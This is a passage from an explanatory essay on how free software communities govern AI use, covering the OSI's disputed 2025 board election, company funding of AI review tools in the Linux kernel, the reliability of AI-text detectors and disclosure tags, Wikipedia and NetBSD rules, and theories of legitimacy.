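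On 20 March the board voted to follow the results "after excluding the names of the candidates" who had not signed the board agreement in time, according to the minutes of the special meeting, Open Source Initiative's *2025-03-20* (2025). It reappointed Piana, who had proposed the AI definition, and appointed Ruth Suehle and McCoy Smith. Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) states that two candidates were excluded because they had not signed "the current board agreement" and a third for returning it late. The word "current" may explain why Kuhn was excluded even though he wrote that he had signed an agreement. FOSS Force later reported that several of the disqualified candidates opposed the AI definition.

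The OSI counted the ballots by single transferable vote. Voters rank the candidates, and if their first choice is no longer a candidate, their ballot goes to the next. Excluding someone therefore didn't necessarily waste their supporters' votes. But 11 of the 159 individual ballots were empty, and some of these may have ranked only excluded candidates. One of the affiliates' 48 ballots was also empty.

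The published totals cover only the remaining candidates, so they don't show whether any of the others would have won. An affiliate's representative asked on the Open Source Initiative's forum for the original results with all candidates included. Anyone could work out whether a removed candidate would have won a Debian vote, because the Secretary publishes every ballot.

The OSI may have had good reasons to want a signed agreement from its directors, but it was wrong to ask for it after the voting, as the board largely conceded in its review. In April the board decided that in future elections it would check candidates' eligibility before voting began and ask them to sign an agreement when they were nominated, but it did not reverse the exclusions.

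The election was one of the few ways the critics could press for a change to the definition, but the three seats they were competing for, on a board of at least eleven, would not have let them rewrite it on their own. According to the minutes of its April meeting (Open Source Initiative, 2025), the board acknowledged that the election had become the main occasion when individuals communicated with the organisation, and the directors insisted on a plan for version 2.0 of the AI definition.

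### Since the election

Stefano Maffulli, the executive director who had led work on the definition, left in October 2025. FOSS Force reported that some people attributed his departure to the election, but that is speculation. On 16 January 2026 the board voted to cancel that spring's election and to set up a working group on how it chooses directors. Berkus voted against cancelling the election, according to the Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026). A month later the board extended the terms of two directors until October and thanked Berkus, a departing member, for his service.

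Deb Bryant, the interim director, had proposed the pause in board elections. The Open Source Initiative's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) describes the elections as "performatively democratic", open to manipulation and representative of only a small group. It adds that the OSI was never a membership organisation and that its board had always kept the right to fill the seats. One reader of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) pointed out that Debian had held binding leadership elections for about as long as the OSI had existed. Another replied that it was unusual for an American charity to elect its board at all.

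The working group was due to make recommendations by September 2026. Duane O'Brien became executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in April, and in May the board approved a fellowship on open source AI. In November, two years after version 1.0 of the definition, the OSI announced in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) that it had held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future.

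### What each body could settle

Debian had more than a thousand eligible voters and a voting method designed for several competing proposals. It never voted on this question because its rules require someone to write the alternatives, and only Zhou had one ready. The OSI gave its staff a mandate and a deadline to write a definition, and they finished on time. A few directors could adopt the definition without asking the members, so critics later challenged who sat on the board as well as the text.

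The two decisions would also have bound different people. A Debian resolution would have applied directly to the archive, so packagers who disagreed would have had to comply. The OSI can apply its definition when it reviews licences, but it can't stop a company from calling any model open source. It has to persuade others to use the definition, with some success so far. According to minutes from September 2025 (Open Source Initiative, 2025), the OSI promoted the definition in EU policy through a letter in which members of the European Parliament criticised companies that call their AI open source while restricting its use.

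One LWN reader said that if the OSI and Debian disagreed about whether a licence was free, he would listen to Debian. Another replied that governments and large companies were more likely to listen to the OSI. Both are probably right, so the OSI has more influence than Debian over the law but less over the volunteers who package software.

Any Debian developer with five seconders could still put the OSI's definition on a ballot beside Zhou's and Glaser's texts, and a ranked vote would show which one the developers prefer. When Zhou withdrew the proposal, he invited others to draft the missing options and promised to time the next attempt so that they would not have to rush.

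## Members employed by companies

The people who drafted the OSI's definition of open source AI took part in a personal capacity, though some worked for companies such as Google and Meta. Debian, the Linux kernel, Wikipedia, Python and the IETF also let employees of AI companies participate on the same terms as everyone else. This arrangement is familiar in free software but more awkward when the employer sells the tool under discussion.

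### Who counts as a volunteer

Debian's constitution and Python's both call their members volunteers, meaning that the project can't order them to do anything, though their employers often can. In the stricter sense, a volunteer is someone nobody pays for the work. Some contributors, such as Linux Foundation fellow Greg Kroah-Hartman, are instead paid by an organization that exists to support the project. Others work for companies with a stake in AI, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA.

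These groups overlap somewhat. Several of the member companies that fund the Linux Foundation sell AI, and Intel and AMD make AI chips as well as the ordinary processors that most of their kernel patches support.

The Linux kernel has the best figures on who employs its contributors. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, traced the 14,344 changes in that version, released that February, to 227 known employers. Unpaid contributors wrote 3.9% of the changes, and he could not establish who employed the people who wrote another 9.8%. Paid developers, including consultants, therefore wrote between 86% and 96%. For version 7.0, released in April, the range widened to between 84% and 96% because more contributors had no known affiliation. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, linked that increase to an influx of newcomers.

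Authorship matters less than acceptance, because maintainers decide what goes in. A maintainer who accepts someone else's patch adds a second sign-off to it, and Corbet counted these too:

| Employer | Share of changes written (6.19) | Share of maintainers' sign-offs on others' changes (6.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Google | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Red Hat | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Microsoft | 3.0% | 3.3% |
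| NVIDIA | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Meta | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| None | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Unknown | 9.8% | 3.1% |

Together, employees of Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta wrote about 16% of the changes and gave about 27% of the maintainer sign-offs. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer at Meta, gave 991 of the company's 1,544 sign-offs.

In 2016 the Linux distributor Red Hat led the companies whose staff signed off on kernel patches, followed by the Linux Foundation, Intel, Linaro and Google, according to ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016). Ten years later, in Linux 6.19, Red Hat was seventh, behind Meta, Google, Intel, Arm, AMD and Linaro. Meta and Google probably employed these maintainers because both companies run huge numbers of Linux servers, not to influence AI policy. But their staff were already in place when the kernel needed one.

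Neither Debian nor Python publishes a comparable count, so most of what is known about their members' employers comes from individual cases. Raphaël Hertzog, who wrote about his vote in Debian's AI ballot, runs his own company, Freexian, which recruits Debian contributors. Python's experimental compiler had both full-time staff and unpaid developers.

### What each safeguard covers

Only Python has an explicit limit. No more than two of its five council members may work for the same employer, so no company can hold a majority of the seats. The rule would still allow three members from three AI companies with the same interests. In the unlikely case that two members abstained because of a conflict of interest, two colleagues from one company could also outvote the fifth member, unless the colleagues had a conflict too.

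The larger gap is that the limit applies only to the council. A core developer and the people who reviewed the change produced Python's guidelines on AI tools, and the project doesn't cap how many people in those roles may share an employer.

Debian relies on individual membership and a secret ballot to limit employers' influence. A company can't buy a vote by sponsoring the project, and a manager can't look up how an employee voted, although the employee could still prove their vote with the code from the ballot. Debian doesn't limit how many of its developers one company may employ, and a secret ballot doesn't prevent a company from gaining influence by hiring people who already agree with it.

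The IETF expects participants to speak for themselves. A company therefore has no official position that a working group must accommodate, and sending fifty employees gives it no more weight than sending one with a good argument. But participants still work for their companies, and the minutes of the AI Preferences meetings don't identify those companies. Attending meetings in Zürich and Toronto is also easier for people whose employers pay for the trip. Companies can bypass the discussion too, as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did when they agreed on their own training signal.

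On Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation's terms of use require people to disclose who is paying them for a contribution. This helps other editors scrutinise an article that a company has paid someone to improve. The rule does little for discussions about AI policy, because an engineer at an AI company who comments in their own time and on their own initiative isn't being paid to comment. Most editors also use pseudonyms, so the rule depends on their honesty.

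The kernel has none of these limits. Its main protection is that many competing companies take part and argue in public, which makes it hard for one company to win acceptance for a change that harms the rest. That protection is weaker when the competitors agree, and most large technology companies now want their staff to use AI.

Some developers therefore want project rules to protect employees from their own employers. In 2025 LWN described companies as pushing their developers to use AI tools. A year later Corbet highlighted a message in which Red Hat developer Lyude Paul argued that, for people who need their jobs, guidelines that go beyond making a person responsible for the code might be the only thing "allowing employees to be responsible with their contributions". If a project refuses generated patches, an engineer whose manager asks for one can answer that the project won't accept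 it.

The developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, had a similar concern. According to a participant in the same discussion, they banned AI-generated contributions partly because they worried that companies would force engineers to "vibe code" their patches (let an AI tool write them with little checking). They have since been reviewing that policy and considering a rule closer to the kernel's, which would give engineers less support for refusing such a demand.

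### Sashiko, a review tool that Google pays for

Roman Gushchin, a Google engineer, announced Sashiko on 17 March 2026. Sashiko collects patches from the kernel's public mailing lists and has an LLM review each one in several stages, so that the model examines it from different angles. Chris Mason, an engineer at Meta, first wrote the instructions Sashiko uses, some of which are general and some specific to one subsystem.

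Gushchin tested Sashiko with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had later fixed, and it found about 53% of them. Gushchin added that human reviewers had missed every one, but that would be true of any such bug, because a bug caught in review never gets into the kernel. The test suggests that Sashiko can find many bugs that people overlook, but it doesn't compare the tool with human reviewers or measure false alarms.

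Google's engineers gave Sashiko's code to the Linux Foundation under a free licence. According to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, Google kept paying for the service that reviews submissions to the main kernel mailing list, including "all compute resources and LLM tokens". (Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge for the use of a model.) The software can work with models from various companies, according to the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*. The kernel's developers could therefore switch to another model without rewriting the tool, but someone else would have to pay for it.

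In *Development tools*, Corbet (2026) welcomed the reviews but worried about what would happen when the money ran out. He hoped the community would still be able to do its own reviews when that happened, and recalled that Google once gave developers free phones and later expected them to buy their own. At a public session of the Technical Advisory Board a few months earlier, he had reminded the audience of BitKeeper, the proprietary program that kernel developers used to manage their code until its owner withdrew the free version in 2005. Torvalds then wrote Git to replace it. Corbet joked that he had asked Torvalds to spend a weekend writing a replacement for the AI tools too.

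Google's gift also changed what some maintainers expected of contributors, without Google needing any of its employees to vote for the change. Within days of the announcement, some maintainers, including Andrew Morton, expected people who sent patches to read Sashiko's reviews and respond to them. In *AI in Linux*, DeVault (2026) argued that the debate became so heated because opponents of AI, who could previously just avoid using it for their own patches, now increasingly had to deal with what it wrote about their work. DeVault also objected that the kernel was lending its reputation to AI companies, which would mention Torvalds's support in boardrooms and to governments.

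### Was Intel's test service the same thing?

Theodore Ts'o, a long-time Google engineer who helps maintain the ext4 file system, argued in May 2026 that the kernel had accepted such gifts before. For years Intel has run a service called the zero-day bot, which tests patches and reports failures to the kernel mailing list. The bot's code was closed, and it ran on expensive hardware in Intel's data centre. Developers were grateful because the reports were useful and false alarms were rare, although Ts'o remembered "some grumbling in the bar" at a conference.

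Ts'o wanted each subsystem to make its own choice about Sashiko, as the kernel had done with earlier tools. The ext4 developers had first sent Sashiko's reviews only to the maintainer and the people who wrote the patches. They were satisfied with the rate of false alarms and decided to have the reviews copied to their whole mailing list.

Laurent Pinchart replied on the kernel mailing list that the two cases were opposites. Intel's closed program ran open-source analysis tools, such as compilers, while Sashiko is an open program that relies on closed models for analysis. Pinchart thought a better comparison was Coverity, a proprietary tool that searches code for errors, which Ts'o had also mentioned.

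Pinchart's distinction matters most if the company stops paying. Developers could still run the same compilers without Intel, though more slowly and on their own machines, whereas without Google they would keep Sashiko's instructions and review procedure but need a model good enough to use them. Anyone can also reproduce a compiler error, while an LLM can raise different objections to the same patch on different days. Ts'o was right that the kernel had never required every helpful service to be free software, and his method of testing the tool on a few people first was a sensible way to decide. Google's funding of Sashiko is a reason to check his claims about false alarms, which other ext4 developers can do because they receive the same reviews.

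### Meta's budget for the networking maintainers

Kicinski (2026), in *[ANN] netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* reported in February that the cycle just ended was the first in which an AI tool had reviewed every submission to the networking maintainers. About 13% of the reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting, so maintainers tried to screen the reviews before they went out. The average patch series went through 2.24 versions before the maintainers were done with it, up from 1.96, which Kicinski attributed to the AI catching more problems. Single patches needed slightly fewer versions than before.

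Kicinski was mainly concerned that the tool would discourage people from reviewing. Human reviews declined slightly that cycle, but so did the amount of work submitted, partly because of the winter break. One cycle isn't enough to tell whether the tool caused the decline.

In August Kicinski wrote that the maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", but that they had secured enough money and access to review each patch with several of the most advanced models, for which Kicinski thanked Meta. Using several models removed some of the errors. Kicinski also proposed letting LLMs take over routine work, such as editing commit messages and perhaps applying patches that trusted people had already reviewed.

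Posch reported this as the kernel using Meta's models. The message, as davidgerard quoted it on a social network, includes thanks to Meta for the budget and the access but doesn't name the models. One reply compared the arrangement to a protection racket, in which the companies responsible for a flood of poor submissions offer the solution. The comparison is unfair to Meta in one respect, since the networking maintainers weren't paying. But they planned to hand more of their work to models while one company covered the cost.

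It is also hard to say who influenced whom. Meta employs Kicinski and gave money to his subsystem. Meta may have been spreading the use of AI through an employee, or Kicinski, who had too much work, may have persuaded the one company he could easily ask. The second explanation seems at least as likely, given how many patches he handles. The effect on the networking subsystem is much the same either way.

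### Free advertising

Kicinski had complained on the kernel mailing list in July 2025 that recording whether "Corp XYZ's Banana AI" had generated a patch was free advertising for AI companies. The kernel project adopted a tag with the model's name anyway, and its documentation used Anthropic's Claude as the example.

DeVault counted just over 1,200 changes with the tag by July 2026. That is a small number for a project that merges more than 14,000 changes in about ten weeks, but the kernel's history is permanent and other projects copy the kernel's practices. Corbet later wrote a patch for a shorter tag, and its example left out Claude's name but kept those of two free tools, Coccinelle and Sparse. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as design, code or tests, which would have given reviewers more information than a brand name does.

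Kroah-Hartman was less worried about the advertising. He pointed out that some people might want to show off their model, while some companies refused to let their developers name one. If so, a tag naming the model would have advertised the companies that wanted the attention and left out the rest, which would also have made it a poor record.

Companies can still advertise their contributions to the kernel. BayLibre, which does kernel work for clients, announced that it ranked 18th by number of changes in version 7.2, a release with a record 2,652 contributing developers. That credit seems fairer because BayLibre's staff did the work and have to answer for it.

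### What would show that an employer changed a decision

An employer could tell its staff how to argue or vote, but the evidence would be in internal messages, which outsiders rarely see. More often, the employer would not need to give an order, because staff who use good AI tools every day may come to like them, and people who already like them may be more willing to work for an AI company.

No published study seems to have compared what employees of AI companies and everyone else on the kernel's mailing lists argued about AI in 2025 and 2026. A researcher could start by classifying each person's arguments, since people use their names on the lists, and then use LWN's database to match those names to employers. Even a clear difference would not show whether the job had changed anyone's mind. Following the same developers as they changed jobs would be more convincing, and they do so often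 enough to make the study possible. Steven Rostedt told the Technical Advisory Board's audience that he had never been promoted within a company but that others had frequently hired him away to a higher position.

Debian's vote record doesn't show where voters work, but it does show that employers would have had to influence many of them to change the result. Marc Haber's permissive text beat Gard Spreemann's ban by 251 votes to 139. For employers to have caused the ban's defeat, at least 57 of the 425 voters, more than one in eight, must have ranked Haber's text above the ban because of their jobs. If employers had instead kept the ban's supporters from voting, they would have had to keep at least 113 away. Nobody knows how many of the voters work for AI companies, so influence on that scale isn't impossible.

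The other communities' records are less useful. English Wikipedia's editors supported their ban so overwhelmingly that a few employees on either side could hardly have changed the result. Torvalds decided the kernel's general position alone. His employer, the Linux Foundation, also owns Sashiko, but the reasons he gave were about whether the tools work, and he had started using them himself. QEMU's ban is the clearest example of employers affecting an AI rule, and the developers adopted it partly to resist those employers.

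Companies have a more visible influence when they pay for tools. Google and Meta made AI reviews free for kernel maintainers who were short of time. This gave the maintainers a practical reason to accept the reviews, so the companies didn't have to win an argument about whether the kernel should use them. The maintainers could have refused, but they would have lost help that many of them found useful.

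### Why projects want the employees

A rule that kept company employees out of decisions about AI would exclude nearly everyone who has to apply those decisions. In the Linux 6.19 cycle, people without an employer gave 1.6% of the maintainers' sign-offs. Kicinski accepted 991 patches from other people in 70 days, about 14 a day. Maintainers with that workload know better than most people whether a disclosure rule for AI-generated patches helps them.

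Some companies' staff also review more code than they submit. Kicinski ranks companies by how much networking code their staff review compared with how much they submit. Meta had the highest score, so it was in effect paying for reviews of its competitors' code. Huawei had the lowest score, and the next lowest were Nokia and Marvell, though Nokia's position may have been temporary. The Technical Advisory Board has published a document that encourages companies to let staff do this kind of community work during paid hours.

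Paid staff may also provide continuity. Of the 5,424 people who first contributed to the kernel between early 2019 and mid-2022, 36% contributed to only one release. Corbet's figures don't separate paid from unpaid newcomers, but people can stay more easily when they are paid for their time.

In the discussion of Paul's message, one participant instead blamed companies for the flood of bad patches that volunteers and overworked maintainers have to review on top of their paid jobs. Both accounts can be true, because a company may pay one person to review patches and twenty to submit them. Board member Shuah Khan described the problem of balancing an employer's interests against those of a community that wants what is good for Linux in the long term.

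AI tools could make unpaid work harder by adding a cost. At the Prague summit, Torvalds described ending each session with a cleanup that takes an AI tool a couple of hours, which a free account won't cover. Corbet asked whether this might cut off bright newcomers. Torvalds replied that the project wants serious developers, and that being serious includes having enough resources, according to LWN's report as LPAR quotes it. LPAR's conclusion that kernel work will now require corporate backing goes too far, since nobody has to use an LLM to send a patch. One person in the discussion of Paul's message was also paying $200 a month for Claude, which is expensive for a hobby but within reach of some individuals. But if reviewers come to expect polish that takes a model hours, unpaid contributors will find it harder to meet the standard.

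Projects can keep employees' work while depending less on their employer. In the same cycle that AI reviews reached every networking patch, Kicinski and colleagues finished moving their automatic testing system from Meta's computers to machines owned by a foundation for the networking developers. Moving the models would be harder because the foundation would have to pay for access itself or run an open-weight model on its own hardware, and a shortage of memory chips had already delayed its next machines.

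## Rules that cannot be checked

An engineer can cite a project's ban to refuse a manager's request for AI-generated patches, but many developers think such bans are useless because nobody can enforce them. Kees Cook made this argument about the kernel in 2025, and others repeated it in German Wikipedia's poll and on the Python forum. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can reliably detect AI use in a finished contribution.
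2. A project can't punish a breach it can't detect.
3. A rule is pointless if the project can't punish people for breaking it.
4. A project therefore shouldn't ban AI.

The first step is outdated for prose but still largely holds for code. The third step is the weakest, because projects already rely on rules they can rarely enforce.

### What detectors can find

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave general-purpose models one document at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English documents written by people. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time, so the claim that nobody can detect AI text was reasonable until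 recently.

Detection is harder when a person and a model share the work. When a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas, the best detector in the smaller sample identified the AI prose 81% of the time. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on text that models produced while doing jobs Wikipedia editors give them, such as summarising an article or removing bias from a sentence. Detectors were 10–40% less accurate on this text than in earlier tests. The models and detectors are now old, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. The explanation still makes sense, though, because a model that has to stay close to an existing text has less room for its usual patterns of writing.

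Even a perfect detector of AI text would not settle every case. English Wikipedia lets editors use an LLM for basic copyedits, so traces of AI in a paragraph don't prove that its author broke the rule.

Code gives reviewers less evidence of AI use, so researchers often look for marks that the tools leave. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for configuration files, commit messages and account names associated with coding agents. By April 2026 they were finding over 320,000 agent-made commits (recorded changes) a month. A count based on pull requests had missed 79% of the projects where they found Claude Code, but their own method missed essentially all the projects using OpenAI's Codex.

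Contributors can also remove credits to AI from their commit messages, and some projects want them to. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. Hora and colleagues found that the developers of Requests, a Python library, make contributors delete such credits and "take full ownership of every line".

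The broadest bans are the hardest to check. Matthias Geiger's proposal for Debian would have applied to a developer who used an LLM to find a bug and then fixed it by hand. Desai and colleagues tested a similar case, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. A three-line bug fix would give either model far less evidence than a story does.

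### The cost of a wrong accusation

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns editors not to rely solely on detection tools or too much on their own judgement. It cites research in which heavy users of LLMs correctly identified AI-written articles about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake.

That conclusion holds only if about half of the pages the expert examines are AI-written. Quaremba and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 5% of new Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated, which would be 50 out of every 1,000. An expert who is right 90% of the time would flag 45 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 articles written by people, so about two out of three accusations would be wrong. Editors do better in practice if they mostly examine pages that already look suspicious. At Gemini 4 Carbon's error rate on the older texts,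 there would probably be no false accusations.

The error rates of AI detectors depend on how people use them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely mislabelled a whole essay as AI, but GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident judgements. The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of texts a person submits. The detector Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that another detector had classified as human-written. If those were all mistakes, an editor who had added 200 passages could expect one false flag.

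On Wikipedia, people make the accusations of AI writing, and their reasons vary. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) covers the 11,882 notices that editors placed on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026, and a survey of 74 students in Vermont. The students took a neutral, unemotional tone as a sign of AI, while the editors were suspicious of enthusiasm. Both groups seemed to be reacting to writing that didn't suit its setting.

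Three editors placed 70% of the notices. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of stated reasons that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, as editors increasingly gave only a link to the noticeboard where they coordinate the cleanup. The researchers didn't check whether the accusations were right. The discussion on the noticeboard may be thorough, but an accused editor has to find it before answering.

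### Catching some breaches

The second step holds for any single breach that nobody notices, but a project can punish some breaches without catching them all. Some contributors leave evidence of using AI. Alex Lum, a long-standing Wikipedia administrator, told Information Age that some link to ChatGPT instead of other Wikipedia pages, or leave in the chatbot's offer to rewrite the text. Someone with years of standing in a project has a lot to lose from one such slip.

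Some projects act on suspicion alone. According to Hora and colleagues, the developers of Deno, a tool for running JavaScript programs, allow AI but reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. That rule is easy to apply, but the developers may reject work from contributors who have done nothing wrong.

In *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a core team member argued that the only way to ensure that no one used AI would be to close public pull requests and vet the core developers' own tools. He rightly called this unreasonable. But he also said that reviewers must treat any submission as possibly hostile, and gave the example of the backdoor that a trusted contributor hid in xz, a compression program. Projects kept their rules against malicious code even though that contributor had evaded them for so long.

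### Rules that rest on good faith

Free software projects already depend on contributors having the right to submit their code, a rule that reviewers can rarely check. A kernel contributor signs a statement claiming this right, and the maintainer usually has no way to know whether it is true. Tim Peters acknowledged that Python's reviewers rarely catch copied code either. The argument that unenforceable rules are pointless would also justify dropping this one.

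Rules against AI use differ from rules against copying code in two ways. A copyright owner outside the project may discover copied code and sue, but nobody outside has a similar reason to look for AI use. Contributors also mostly agree that they shouldn't steal code, but many see nothing wrong with using an LLM. An honour system works best when most people would follow the rule anyway. That was a reasonable assumption on English Wikipedia, where almost every participant supported the ban, but not in the kernel, where most contributors probably used LLMs.

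A ban can also make it easier for people to say that they oppose AI. A developer of the mapping program QGIS, Even Rouault, argued in *Tightening AI submission policy?* (2026) that if enough members declared the technology unacceptable, others would feel more comfortable expressing similar views. This would help an employee under pressure to use AI. But members who use AI have reason to object to a ban, because they would belong to a project that had officially condemned how they work.

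The best argument for the fourth step is that an unenforceable ban can do harm. Honest contributors give up a useful tool while dishonest ones keep using it, and reviewers lose information because nobody admits to using AI. Peters opposed a ban in Python because of this loss of information. Whether the loss matters depends on how much people disclose when AI is allowed.

### How much people disclose

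DeVault counted just over 1,200 kernel commits with the "Assisted-by" tag between September 2025 and 23 July 2026. The kernel's maintainers merge more than 14,000 changes every ten weeks, so they probably merged over 60,000 in that time, about 2% of them with the tag. In the 7.3 cycle that followed, the share was about 10%.

The count of tagged patches is a minimum for the number that involved AI. It shows that many contributors were willing to disclose AI use, and it gives maintainers a list of patches to re-examine if a tool turns out to cause a particular fault. It can't show how fast AI use grew, because the kernel's documentation only began asking for the tag in early 2026 and more people may have learned about it since. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) points out that a tag can mean that AI found the bug, traced its origin, wrote the patch or reviewed it. In that study, 30% of fixes declared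 AI use, three times the share for the 7.3 cycle as a whole, so disclosure rates for one kind of work may not apply to another. The kernel's maintainers concluded that the tag gave no reliable signal and dropped it in October 2026.

Disclosure rates are low elsewhere too. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared 11 quantum computing projects with 8 mainstream scientific Python projects. In 2026, the median quantum project had AI disclosures on 0.43% of its pull requests, and the median mainstream project on 4.56%. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the quantum projects do. Asking may therefore help, although the two groups may also use AI to different degrees. In one project, half of the year's commits had a disclosure, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

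Disclosure can still help reviewers when contributors provide it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes it as a way to decide how closely to review a submission, and quotes the maintainers of Spec Kit, a programming toolkit, who want to know "how much scrutiny to apply". But a missing disclosure tag is not a good reason to review a patch less closely, because most AI-assisted patches probably don't have one.

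These figures weaken the argument that a ban would deprive reviewers of information. Even where the project allowed AI and asked for disclosure, most people who used it apparently didn't say so.

### Rules about visible marks

A project can avoid much of the detection problem by basing a rule on something anyone can see. English Wikipedia's editors did this in August 2025, when they added a criterion for speedy deletion known as G15, for LLM-generated pages that no person has reviewed. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, the criterion relied on three objective signs:

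- text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about…";
- references to sources that don't exist;
- references to sources that have nothing to do with the subject.

heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains the reasoning behind the first sign, which is that a person who leaves such a phrase in has not even proofread the text. The other signs in Wikipedia's guide, such as inflated claims of importance, were not enough for speedy deletion.

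The three signs are evidence of missing review more than of AI use. An invented reference is a serious fault even if a person made it up, so a mistake about who wrote the page does less harm. Someone can escape the rule by deleting the chatbot's phrases and checking that the sources exist. That is part of the review editors wanted, though perhaps not the most important part, which is checking that the sources support the text.

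404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument for the policy, which is that people who can generate bogus content quickly are a problem unless editors can delete it "just as quickly". Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide reserves speedy deletion for pages that are obviously LLM-generated throughout, show no plausible human review and aren't worth keeping. If the subject deserves an article, editors should rewrite the page or cut it down. Ilyas Lebleu called speedy deletion a "band-aid" because pages without the obvious signs still had to go through the ordinary process.

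Since then, editors have adopted rules that no longer rely only on visible marks. Their August 2026 amendment on "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" leaves more to an administrator's judgement. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content covers editors who have a history of AI use and are now blocked or mostly inactive. Others may undo a series of their edits without reviewing each one if the timing and pattern match edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text after checking it and its sources, and then becomes responsible for it. This saves a lot of work, but some good edits are lost because nobody takes the time to restore them.

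Software can also look for visible marks before anyone makes an accusation. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning reaches honest newcomers who don't know the rule, but people trying to get around the rule can easily evade it.

### NetBSD's presumption

The developers of NetBSD, a free operating system, dealt with uncertainty differently. Their *Commit Guidelines* already barred "tainted" code, meaning code whose licence might not allow the project to distribute it. In May 2024, they added that code from a large language model "is presumed to be tainted code" (*Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website*, 2024). Nobody may commit it without prior written approval from the core team, which settles disputes among developers.

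The presumption means that nobody has to show which program a model copied from, which would be hard to prove. Instead, the person who wants to use the code has to persuade the core team that it is safe. But someone still has to know that a model wrote the code, and NetBSD relies on its committers to be honest about this and to ask other contributors where their code came from.

The rule still seems to be in force, though the evidence is thin. A user quoted it as current in *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, an undated discussion on the forum of FreeBSD, a related system. The user was installing NetBSD in case FreeBSD adopted a weaker rule. It isn't clear how often the core team has given its approval.

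### Conduct and blame

Some rules bind conduct by changing what people submit or what the project accepts. Others only settle in advance who is to blame if something goes wrong. Wikipedia's speedy-deletion criterion binds conduct, because an administrator will delete a page with invented references whatever its author thinks of the rule. Hora and colleagues found that 43.4% of AI policies make the human contributor accountable for the work. On its own, such a clause changes nothing when a patch arrives, but it matters later, when a maintainer wants to know whom to ask about a fault or whom to stop trusting.

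Rules that assign blame can also limit what people contribute. People who expect blame may check their work more carefully, and Python's maintainers can block contributors who repeatedly send poor submissions. NetBSD's rule binds committers who respect it, but it only assigns blame to those who secretly ignore it, since they can't plead that the legal position was unclear if they are found out.

Holding contributors responsible for their code works reasonably well for quality, because bugs tend to show up while the contributor is still around to fix them. It works less well for copyright, because a claim may arrive years later, when the contributor has left and the project is still distributing the code. Knowing who was at fault won't remove the code from users' computers.

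Holding contributors accountable for faults in their patches does not address the environmental objection to LLMs. Holger Levsen objected to the damage LLMs do to the climate, which happens when someone uses the model, even if the resulting patch is flawless and has no fault to trace back to them. A community that shares this objection needs a rule that its members will follow when nobody can check, so it has to persuade most of them before adopting one.

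## Disputes over legitimacy

A community that can't check whether people follow its AI rules needs members who opposed a rule to follow it anyway. Whether they do depends largely on legitimacy, which here means that the people who lost think they ought to go along with the decision even if they disagree with it. A decision without legitimacy can still be binding if maintainers enforce it.

### Reasons to accept a defeat

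Much of the theory of legitimacy comes from research on the European Union, whose laws reach people who had little direct say in them. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between "input" legitimacy, where people accept a rule because they took part in making it, and "output" legitimacy, where they accept it because it solves their problems. In 2013 the political scientist Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, whether outsiders can follow it, and whether the people in charge have to answer for it. Schmidt argued that wide participation can make up for middling results, and good results for thin participation. A good process can't make up for a bad decision in this way, though a bad process can discredit a good decision. The Open Source Initiative ran into this problem in 2025, when it disqualified board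 candidates after the voting and gave critics of its AI definition a second grievance unrelated to AI.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can either leave or stay and complain. Leaders listen more carefully to members who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most go first, and the organisation loses its most useful critics.

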